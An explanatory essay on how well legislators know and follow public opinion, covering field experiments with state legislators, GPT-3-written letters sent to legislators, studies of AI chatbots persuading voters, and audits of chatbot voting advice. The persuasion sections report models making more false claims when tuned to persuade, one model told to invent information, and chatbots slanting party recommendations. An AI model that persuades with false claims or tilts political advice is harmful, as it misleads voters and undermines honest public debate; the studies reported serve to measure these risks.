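Even legislators who want to follow their voters will fail if they misjudge what those voters want. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 surveys in 2012 and 2014 from American politicians, mainly state legislators and state legislative candidates. In 2014 they asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with particular policies. They compared the answers with a national survey of 56,200 people, matched to districts.

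| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average estimate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Abortion always available by choice | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| Legal status for working undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −9 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −7 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | +4 |
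| Police questioning of suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% | +12 |

The first five policies are liberal and the last two conservative, so every error made voters look more conservative than they were. Both Democrats and Republicans made this mistake, but Republicans' errors were larger. On background checks, a legislator trying to follow the district's majority could easily have voted against that majority.

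Politicians' estimates of support in their districts were higher where real support was higher, but they were too conservative nearly everywhere. This could help explain how state policy can be highly responsive to opinion and still match the majority only half the time.

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians judge opinion from the people who contact them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. They were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans, which fits the larger errors among Republican politicians. The evidence is only suggestive, because the parties differ in many other ways.

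The errors also appear in countries with very different politics. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. On the average issue, 81 percent of the politicians overestimated how conservative the public was. On immigration, however, Canadian and German politicians underestimated how conservative voters were.

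The explanation based on contact had much weaker support. Except on pensions, Pilet and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people with conservative views contacted politicians more than people with liberal views. They suggest other possible causes, including conservatives expressing their views more memorably and business groups lobbying politicians.

*Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* (Pereira 2021) provides evidence for two further causes. Swedish members of parliament were 12 points less likely to identify the majority view correctly when white-collar voters disagreed with their party's typical voter. They also overestimated support for policies they personally favoured. In a separate experiment, Pereira had some success correcting such errors among Swiss local officials.

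Some of the officials' apparent error may come from the polls used to measure public opinion. Matsusaka observed that early polls on ballot measures predict the final vote badly, so a politician who expects support for background checks to shrink during a campaign may be partly right. In the Swiss experiment, Pereira avoided this problem by comparing officials' guesses with the results of real referendums held days later. For the American figures, the consistent direction of the errors is better established than their exact size.

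### Officials and AI

No published study appears to measure how accurately officials judge public opinion on AI. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of US local policymakers' own views in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI, and they favoured specific policies on issues such as data privacy and unemployment caused by AI. They expected more surveillance, misinformation and polarisation, but also benefits for innovation and infrastructure. Many felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

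Results on other subjects do not show whether officials would overestimate or underestimate public support for AI rules. That support does not closely follow the usual left-right division, so a tendency to overestimate how conservative voters are may not apply. If officials form their impressions from the people they meet, they may hear too much from AI companies and well-off professionals, and underestimate how strongly the public favours safety. If they project their own views onto voters, the local officials who support oversight may overestimate public support for it.

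A cheap survey could ask state legislators what percentage of their district wants compulsory safety tests for frontier models, and ask residents of the district whether they want them. If legislators were badly wrong, showing them the results might change some votes. If they knew that most of their constituents wanted the tests and still voted against them, the obstacle would be something other than a lack of information.

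### What a percentage leaves out

Many people who answer survey questions on AI policy know little about it. When the Program for Public Consultation (2025) asked Americans how much they had heard about the concerns over AI, 28 percent said a lot and 35 percent said a little or nothing. In the seven-country survey, only about 23 percent of respondents correctly answered three basic questions, such as which of several names was an AI company. This group favoured safety about as much as the other respondents, so ignorance probably doesn't explain that preference. But knowing such basic facts does little to prepare people to judge detailed rules, such as whether an AI company should have to report incidents within three days.

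Opinions can also shift with the information people receive. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating it. Giving respondents a briefing with arguments from both sides brings their answers closer to informed opinions, but answers given after a few minutes of reading can't show what people would think after a year of public debate.

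Surveys also count strong and weak feelings equally. Someone who has lost a job to AI and someone who barely cares about the subject each add one to the total. Asking how urgent the issue is helps only a little, because ticking "extremely urgent" takes no more effort than ticking "somewhat". A conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between imaginary candidates who differ on AI testing as well as taxes, health care and party, would give a better idea of how many votes the issue could change.

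Agreement between a poll and a law is weak evidence that public opinion shaped the law. According to the Institute for Family Studies, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in summer 2025 against preempting state AI rules, a proposal that most voters opposed. The senators may have been following voters, listening to state officials who wanted to keep their powers, or acting on their own view that preemption was a bad idea. Within months, some members of Congress were trying again to preempt state rules, although public opinion hadn't changed. A field experiment on legislators could help separate these explanations.

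## Field experiments on elected officials

Legislators who read polls of their districts may vote with their districts more often simply because they already wanted to follow voters. The effect of expert advice is also hard to isolate, because party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*).

Field experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning which legislators receive the information, so that those who receive it and those who don't are alike on average in ideology, ambition and everything else. The researcher also doesn't have to find out what each legislator knew beforehand, which helps because Zelizer found legislators more willing to accept information than to admit ignorance.

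The main drawback of these experiments is the small number of possible subjects. The United States has only about 7,300 state legislators. A researcher can email all of them and count clicks and replies, or spend months inside one legislature and observe what a hundred or so people do about real bills.

### Learning what voters think

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. The survey collected about 150 answers for each of the 70 House districts, enough to estimate support to within roughly eight percentage points. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with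 their constituents than those who didn't. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to be more responsive than they normally manage to be.

Alexander Coppock reanalysed Butler and Nickerson's data in 2014 and concluded that the information had also spread to colleagues with similar ideologies, nearly doubling its total effect. In *Information Spillovers* (2016), he corrected a coding error that had made all the legislators look equally close in ideology. After the correction, there was insufficient evidence that legislators who heard the information second-hand had changed their behaviour. The correction concerned only this spread, so Butler and Nickerson's original comparison still stands.

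A larger experiment was much less encouraging. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 state legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on an online dashboard. Only 11 percent did so, and those who looked were no more accurate about what their constituents wanted.

One difference is the effort required. Butler and Nickerson sent each legislator the few relevant figures, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look them up on a dashboard. So few did that even a strong effect on them would barely change the average. If the dashboard had changed the minds of one in five readers, that would have been only about 2 percent of the legislators invited. But the effort required can't explain why the legislators who did look learned nothing.

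The subject of the polls may explain more of the difference, since officials seem more willing to believe a poll about a decision they are facing now. New Mexico's legislators were about to vote on proposals that few of them could have had time to discuss with voters. When Pereira succeeded in correcting Swiss officials, the polls also concerned concrete questions that voters were about to decide. The dashboard, by contrast, covered familiar national issues, on which politicians have years of impressions to weigh against a surprising poll result.

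The two experiments also measured different outcomes: Butler and Nickerson looked at votes, and Kalla and Porter at beliefs. A legislator could change a vote without changing their beliefs about what the district wants. Legislators who receive a poll know that somebody has measured their district's opinion and could tell voters about a mismatch. That would raise Δp in the compliance condition, the electoral reward for following the voters. The difference in results could also be due to chance, because the New Mexico experiment covered one small legislature in one short session.

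An experiment on AI policy could separate the effect of learning constituents' views from the effect of fearing exposure. In the week of a vote on compulsory AI testing, researchers could send district polls to two random groups of legislators and tell only one group that a newspaper would publish the poll results next to their votes. If both groups shifted equally towards their districts' views, ignorance had been the obstacle, but if only the group told about the newspaper shifted, the legislators had needed pressure more than information.

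### Emails about AI policy

The best-known experiment of this kind on AI measured a much weaker outcome than a vote. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar about AI (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails included a story, others included neutral facts with a fact sheet, and those sent to a control group included only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each email also stressed either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions in all. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024).

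Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better than expert information. Ethics attracted as much interest as competition, regardless of party.

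These percentages are relative increases, so most offices could still have ignored every version. If, for illustration, 10 percent of control offices had engaged, the share would have been 12.8 percent with expert information and 13.4 percent with stories.

Clicks are also very weak evidence that legislators learned anything or voted differently. An assistant may have opened the link and closed it seconds later, and the legislator may never have heard of it. Even a legislator who attended the whole webinar might have kept the same opinions, or formed new ones that never affected a vote. Part of the increase may only mean that a page about AI is more interesting than a page about a think tank. The experiment is good evidence about how to get an office's attention, which an advocate needs first, but it can't show that stories and facts are equally good at informing anyone.

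Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, which suggests that they wanted help. But offices in well-resourced legislatures were also more likely to engage, so the legislatures with the fewest staff, which presumably needed help most, were less likely to take it. The experiment took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when emails about AI policy were still fairly unusual.

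### Briefings on real bills

Zelizer got much closer to lawmaking by working as an unpaid intern for a bipartisan veterans' caucus in a Southern state legislature. (A caucus is an informal group of legislators interested in the same subject.) In the first experiment, in 2015, Zelizer prepared one-page reports on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each of 76 legislators. At each meeting, Zelizer explained what problem each of the four bills addressed, what it would change and what it would cost. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and 74 attended in person.

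The outcome was whether legislators cosponsored a bill, meaning they publicly added their names in support. They cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills they had not been briefed on and 13.5 percent of those they had. That is about one extra cosponsor for every 20 times Zelizer explained a bill. With four bills per meeting, it is one for every five meetings, which is a large effect for 15-minute conversations.

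More support for bills does not always mean better lawmaking, but the votes on one bill hint that legislators were listening to what the briefings said. The bill's original draft contained a serious error, which the briefings described. Of the 55 legislators who had not been briefed on the bill, 51 voted for it. Of the 21 who had, 16 did, three or four fewer than the same rate would have produced. Zelizer acknowledges that this is a single bill, chosen after the fact. The sponsor had also removed the error by the time of the floor debate, so some briefed legislators may have withheld support because of a flaw that no longer existed. On a subject that changes as fast as AI, a briefing could easily leave legislators with outdated objections.

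The briefings had the most effect on legislators who were already inclined to agree with a bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured agreement by how often a legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's other bills. At an average level of agreement, a briefing raised the chance of support from 5.1 to 10.7 percent. At low levels, it made hardly any difference. Zelizer notes that better information might make a legislature more polarised by helping members act on their existing leanings. If the same holds for AI, briefings on a testing bill would lead some sympathetic legislators to support it publicly but would convert few opponents.

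In a third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Discussion raised support for those bills, especially among members of the party that had not sponsored them. Normally, legislators were less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's ideology was no further from their own. Discussion nearly removed this difference. Zelizer says it is not clear why. Perhaps members of the other party had been wary of bills when they had no trusted colleague to ask about them, and the meetings gave them one.

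### How a position spreads between colleagues

Legislators who are short of time often look to colleagues for guidance, which political scientists call cue-taking. It is hard to measure because legislators take cues from friends they would probably have voted with anyway.

Zelizer used the legislators' shared offices to measure whether a briefing also affected colleagues. Most of the legislators shared a suite with one or two others, and their assistants sat together in a common room. Because briefings on each bill were assigned at random, whether a legislator's officemate was briefed was also random. Zelizer repeated the briefings in 2016 and combined the data from the two years. A briefing raised a legislator's own cosponsorship by 4.5 percentage points, and having a briefed officemate raised it by 3.5 points, or 79 percent as much.

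The timing of the effects also suggests cue-taking. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, reports that the briefings took place between weeks five and eight of a session of about 14 weeks. Effects on the briefed legislators began around week eight or nine, but effects on their officemates began only in week ten or later. Cues also mattered only for bills that reached the floor, adding 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. Legislators apparently asked colleagues, or copied their officemates, when they had to take a position soon.

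The 79 percent figure is much less reliable than it looks. According to Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018), the first year's data alone show no effect of cues, so the finding depends on the second year. Legislators who had both a briefing and a briefed officemate cosponsored 11.8 points more, which Zelizer takes as a sign that cues and briefings reinforce each other. But the second experiment never briefed two officemates on the same bill, so that estimate comes from the first year, when cues alone showed no effect. In a 2022 interview for Grossmann's podcast episode *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer put the effect of cues at about 60 percent of the effect of a briefing.

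Other research on cues is mixed. Zelizer cites a study of Congress that used the random allocation of offices and found no important influence between neighbours. This may not contradict the Southern result, since Zelizer's legislators mostly chose their officemates and shared a suite with people they trusted. In the same podcast, the political scientist Christian Fong says that when members of Congress joined a committee partway through a term, colleagues who usually cosponsored their bills began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects, by about four votes per session. The seats were not randomly assigned, but an election or a new majority is unlikely to explain the change because it happened partway through a term.

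If cues do spread in this way, a few members could improve many votes on AI if they are well informed, or worsen as many if they are misinformed or captured. Who briefs those members may also matter. In the second year's experiment, Zelizer also had an advocate from a veterans' interest group brief some legislators. Those briefings raised cosponsorship by 0.7 points, compared with 4.4 for Zelizer's own that year, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure that the two effects differed.

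### Letters from people who do not exist

Officials learn from letters and emails what some voters think and, because writing takes effort, how much they care. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether a machine could imitate these messages. As they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six subjects, including gun control and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote new letters based on these. Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to more than 7,100 state legislators, roughly half of them written by students and half by GPT-3. Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the students' emails and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023).

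The headline slightly overstates the result. With about 16,000 letters of each kind, a gap of 1.9 points in reply rates is too large to be chance, so some offices did notice a difference. Reply rates were almost the same for letters on guns and health, but about four points lower for machine-written letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. One machine-written letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. The legislator wrote back to ask about the name and suggested meeting in person.

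A reply is an uncertain sign that an office believed a letter was genuine. An office may send a standard answer to any letter that looks civil, or take a letter seriously and never reply. Most of the human-written letters also went unanswered. Students wrote them for the experiment, so they weren't from constituents either. Kreps and Kriner therefore compared two kinds of invented mail, and offices answered both at nearly the same rate.

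The technology has since improved. Current models rarely make the Rebecca Johnson mistake, and anyone can ask them to mention a local school or a closed factory. John Kaehny of the watchdog group Reinvent Albany told Gothamist that a malicious sender could also take real names from a voter database. Officials today should assume that the text of a letter is no evidence that a constituent wrote it.

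Software that detects machine-written text is a limited remedy. Kreps and Kriner mention detectors that were right nearly 90 percent of the time. Suppose an office gets 1,000 letters, of which 100 are machine-written. A detector that is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds would catch 90 of the 100, but it would also flag 90 of the 900 written by people, so half of the flagged letters would be human-written. A filter that blocked all machine-written text would also block letters from constituents who use a chatbot because they find it hard to write to an official.

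### How much officials trust their mail

The damage from false letters depends on how much attention officials give real ones, and congressional staff seem to give them little when making policy. In LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, staff describe sorting messages by topic, counting them and replying with a thank-you letter that states the member's position. They see these replies as a way to educate constituents and keep them happy. Members may learn what constituents wrote from a mail report or a conversation, but the process doesn't prioritize using it in policy decisions.

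Genuine mail is also a poor sample of the public. Education is one of the most consistent predictors of who takes part in politics, and only a minority of people write or call. In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) reported that 22 percent of American adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. The true share is probably about one in seven, because people exaggerate their civic activity and politically active people are more likely to answer such surveys. Even so, the volume of messages regularly overwhelms staff.

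The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that lawmakers and their staff now use AI to sort constituent mail, write speeches and draft amendments. One model can now write a letter and another can file it, with hardly any human attention. AI sorting could help an overloaded office find the few letters that contain something new, such as a nurse's account of an AI system failing in a hospital. It could equally reduce all the letters to a tally of topics, which is the easiest part of the mail to fake.

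Part of the loss is in how officials regard constituents who write to them. In the opinion piece *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe recalls that even a representative who disagreed with a constituent's rebuttal could respect the effort behind it. Now a cheap subscription can produce 2,500 polished words in seconds. Citizens' views may change too, and *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out a plan to test whether people who learn about machine-written mail come to see less point in contacting their representatives.

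Kreps and Kriner suggest that officials should rely more on district polls and town meetings. Polls would be a better guide than mail even if every letter were genuine. But when Kalla and Porter offered legislators something very similar to district polls for free, nearly nine in ten did not look at it.

### What legislators are willing to learn

The experiments give fairly good evidence that legislators will use information that someone brings them about a bill they must decide on, but much weaker evidence that they will look for it themselves. For AI policy, this suggests that paying a few trusted staff to visit legislators' offices before a vote is a better option than building another website.

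How much such staff could achieve is uncertain, because Zelizer worked under unusually easy conditions. Veterans' bills are popular with both parties, and none of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans. A one-page report on an AI testing bill would compete with reports from the companies the bill would regulate. Supporting an AI rule may also lose a politician donations, whereas cosponsoring a popular bill carries almost no risk. The legislature had part-time members and few staff, so they may have learned more from a short briefing than a senator with policy advisers would. And since the experiments covered a single session or less, nobody knows whether the legislators remembered any of the information a year later.

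Ethical concerns partly explain why the evidence comes from uncontroversial bills. Zelizer chose such bills as a precaution, because an experiment that changes legislators' positions might change the law for everyone else. On a close vote about AI, briefing a random half of a legislature could decide the outcome. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by briefing half of the legislators in the fifth week of the session and the rest in the eighth, all before the vote, and comparing the two groups' public positions between the briefings.

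## Experiments on what informs and persuades voters

A representative gains little by doing what voters want if the voters never hear about it. But it is hard to test whether better-informed voters are better represented, because places where people follow politics closely tend to differ from other places in wealth, education and much else. Researchers can use newspaper markets to get around this problem.

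### Local newspapers and members of Congress

A newspaper has more reason to follow a member of Congress when nearly all its readers live in that member's district than when they are spread evenly across five districts and each member represents only a fifth of them. Harvard IQSS's *Information and accountability* explains that the fit between newspaper markets and districts therefore affects how much political news voters see, for reasons that have little to do with the representative. Researchers can use this as a natural experiment, in which circumstances determine who gets the treatment.

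*Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) used the fit between newspaper markets and congressional districts to study the US House of Representatives. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Feet to the Fire*, the data came from 161 newspapers covering an average of 385 districts between 1991 and 2002. A typical newspaper ran about a hundred stories a year on its local representatives, and newspapers that covered only one district ran up to 50 percent more.

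Where the press covered a representative less, voters were less likely to remember the representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. Snyder and Strömberg found that representatives with little coverage also testified at fewer congressional hearings and voted against their party less often, and that their districts received less federal money. According to Columbia Journalism Review, coverage increased appearances at hearings by almost 50 percent and spending by 10 percent.

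This is good evidence that coverage makes representatives work harder for their districts, but weaker evidence that it makes them vote as their districts wish. Almost every district wants more federal money, whereas voters within a district may disagree about an AI bill. A closely watched representative may seek more funding but still vote by ideology, which would be consistent with Matsusaka, who found no reliable effect of media attention on state legislators' votes. The natural experiment is also imperfect, because newspaper markets match districts worst in big cities near state borders and in gerrymandered areas, where politics may differ for other reasons.

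### Sending voters the facts

If newspapers improve representation by informing voters, sending voters the facts directly might also improve it. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of coordinated field experiments in several countries. Before an election, researchers gave voters nonpartisan information about how their politicians had performed. In Uganda, for example, they texted voters about the quality of two levels of local government.

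The teams running these trials registered their analysis plans in advance. *Metaketa I*, a brief on the project from the research network EGAP, explains that people often draw conclusions from one striking study, while studies that find no effect go unpublished. In these trials, good and bad news about an incumbent each changed support by close to zero. Dunning and colleagues found no evidence overall that typical campaigns to give voters such information affect how people vote.

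The two findings are compatible, because Snyder and Strömberg measured what politicians did and Dunning and colleagues measured how people voted. A text message shortly before an election arrives after the incumbent has done the work or neglected it, whereas a newspaper that runs a hundred stories a year gives a representative a reason to act beforehand. The compliance condition depends on the Δp that the representative expects when making a decision, and a representative who fears bad coverage may expect to lose more votes than the coverage would actually cost.

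The newspapers also supplied far more information, and not only voters but also challengers and donors could read it. One message is unlikely to change a vote unless the reader learns something new from it. Exploratory analyses of the trials suggest that information may work better when it is local and concerns a particular politician whose record voters don't know. Those conditions may hold for a legislator's record on AI, but a single mailing about it would still be more like the text messages than the newspapers.

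### Chatbots that try to persuade

Unlike a text message, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

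A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. Telling the model to use facts and evidence did more, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Extra training also helped. A small, freely available model became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one once a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies each time. A campaign or foreign government therefore doesn't need the most advanced AI to persuade people.

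Hackenburg and colleagues also used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The table compares the average conversation with an estimate for a chatbot with every setting chosen to maximise persuasion.

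| | Average | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

On these figures, the average conversation contained about one false claim, and the most persuasive kind contained six or seven. The false claims don't seem to have changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model gets more facts wrong when it has to produce many of them quickly.

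### Candidates, advertisements and debaters

In December 2025, on the day *Science* published those results, *Nature* published experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues on whether chatbots can change voters' views of candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American part. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported that candidate and had a larger effect on people who opposed the candidate. Experiments during national elections in Canada and Poland had similar results.

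In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A voter can move that far, for example from 90 to 86, and still prefer Trump. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports a shift of nearly 15 points among sceptics on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. AI policy is probably more like that measure than a presidential race, because few people have a settled opinion on it.

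In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. If campaigns used such chatbots, the accuracy of the information voters received would depend on which side contacted them.

Myers and Rosenbluth, in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that a short conversation with a chatbot was about four times as persuasive as a television advertisement. This widely reported comparison needs care because, as Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Lin and colleagues took the advertisement figures from earlier experiments with different participants.

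Chen and colleagues tested both in one experiment and found a much smaller advantage. Chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points for giving immigrants without legal status cheaper in-state college tuition, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. The chatbots typically wrote over 600 words, which take much longer to read than the video took to watch, so the video may well have done better per minute of a voter's attention.

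In earlier experiments, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The later British experiments also found that tailoring added little, but they found that conversation did increase persuasion.

AI now persuades people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and averaged eight paid hours of research. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The debaters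 matched the AI only when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a human, which reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up.

The size of these effects is better established than the reason for them. Limiting the AI's speed changed other things besides the number of facts, and Chen and colleagues found no overall increase in persuasion when they told models to use facts and evidence. That instruction made the Claude models somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Banning one style of argument to prevent manipulation might therefore work on some models and fail on others.

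### Chatbots that inform

A chatbot can also help voters without trying to persuade them. Velez, Green and Sevi built one that draws its answers from official party documents and tested it in three experiments aimed at young adults (*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions*). Users learned more about where the parties stood, but the effects on which party they preferred were weaker. The tool can still succeed at informing people without changing their preferences, because they may learn what a party stands for and still have good reasons to support it. Sevi told Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, that relying on party platforms, speeches and voter guides helps the chatbot avoid misinformation.

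Chatbots can also correct false political beliefs, but they are less effective when people have been warned that they are biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot reduced agreement with a misconception by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The reduction was 28 percent smaller, at 0.86 points, among people who had first read a strong warning that the chatbot was biased against their party. A politician could therefore help keep supporters believing a false claim about an AI bill by accusing the chatbot of bias instead of defending the claim. Such warnings are sometimes justified, so teaching people to trust chatbots more is not a good solution.

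### Chatbots as voting advisers

Several European audits have found that general chatbots give unreliable voting advice. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) tested models on 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an established German tool that compares voters' views with party positions. The models' answers agreed with left-wing parties more than 75 percent of the time on average, and much less with other parties. This doesn't prove that the models' voting advice is biased, because a model could lean left in its own answers and still match a conservative voter with a conservative party.

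Danish researchers tested voting advice more directly by asking chatbots to recommend parties to invented voters. The chatbots suggested some parties far more often than others, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority warned people against using chatbots to decide how to vote, according to University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

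The most detailed of these audits took place in Japan, where the parties published their manifestos only days before a snap election in February 2026. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (2026), Miyazaki and Hall sent 36,300 requests to five models from three companies, asking which of 11 parties an invented voter should choose. Most of the invented voters gave an opinion on a single policy and called that policy their most important issue.

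If the voter opposed amending the constitution, the models were 37 to 98 percentage points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, depending on the model. At least two other parties, the Social Democrats and Reiwa Shinsengumi, also opposed an amendment, so a neutral adviser would have mentioned all three or divided its recommendations among them. The models did not always favor the left, though, since three of the five models most often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party when voters gave no opinion.

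Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to what the models could read. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while major Japanese news outlets block them, and some models classified the party's newspaper as independent journalism. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* presents this explanation as established, but the models still favoured the Communists when Miyazaki and Hall turned off web search. The effect became much weaker in two of the four models they retested, so access probably matters for those. In three newer models it changed by six points or less. In Claude Opus 4.6, for example, it was 43 points with search and 42 without. The party's open pages may have influenced these models through their training data, but the audit didn't test that.

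All five models favoured the same party, so asking a second chatbot would have been little protection. This weakens the hope that several models would make different mistakes and so correct one another. Real voters may be more careful than the invented ones. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* describes a man who suspected that the AI was telling him what he wanted to hear. He asked it to answer as a neutral third party, then went to hear the party leaders speak.

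### From a paid study to a real campaign

The persuasion experiments paid people to take part, and participants in Lin and colleagues' studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Because paying people ensures that they listen, the results show what a conversation can do once it happens, but not how many voters would choose to have one with a campaign's chatbot.

People may also resent being contacted by a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked Americans and Britons to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot trying to change their opinion. Its subtitle refers to "persuasion and AI penalties", though people may react differently to a real message than to an imagined one.

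Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the debater and canvasser experiments after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot messages a million voters and 2 percent of them have a full conversation with it. If each conversation moves opinion by 12.9 points, average opinion among the million moves by about 0.26 points, of which only about 0.04 would remain at a similar follow-up. The campaign could keep more of the effect by holding the conversations just before the election, but its opponents could do the same.

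Conversations can also lead people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour in experiments that gave participants a real petition to sign. In another test by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaded people to give away 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while professional canvassers persuaded them to give about 7 pence more. But signing or donating straight after a conversation takes only a moment, and a vote may be weeks away. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

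Chatbots that people already use don't have to compete for attention in the same way. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections. These users bring their own questions and can come back every day, so a small slant in the answers might add up in a way that one campaign message would not. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the models could influence political contests by choosing which positions their models promote. Those companies have a direct interest in how AI is regulated. Researchers could test for such a slant by repeating the Japanese audit with questions about AI bills and checking whether each company's model gives more favorable answers about the rules that the company prefers.

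## Money, lobbying and lawmaking on AI

AI companies can influence regulation more directly by hiring lobbyists and funding election campaigns than through their chatbots' answers. Records of that spending show who tried to influence the law, but not who succeeded. Political scientists disagree about whose wishes become law even on older subjects with decades of data.

### Whose wishes become law

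In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans wanted with what the federal government did. According to The Journalist's Resource, their data covered 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002. For each proposed change, they used surveys to estimate support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed it, and whether the government made the change within four years.

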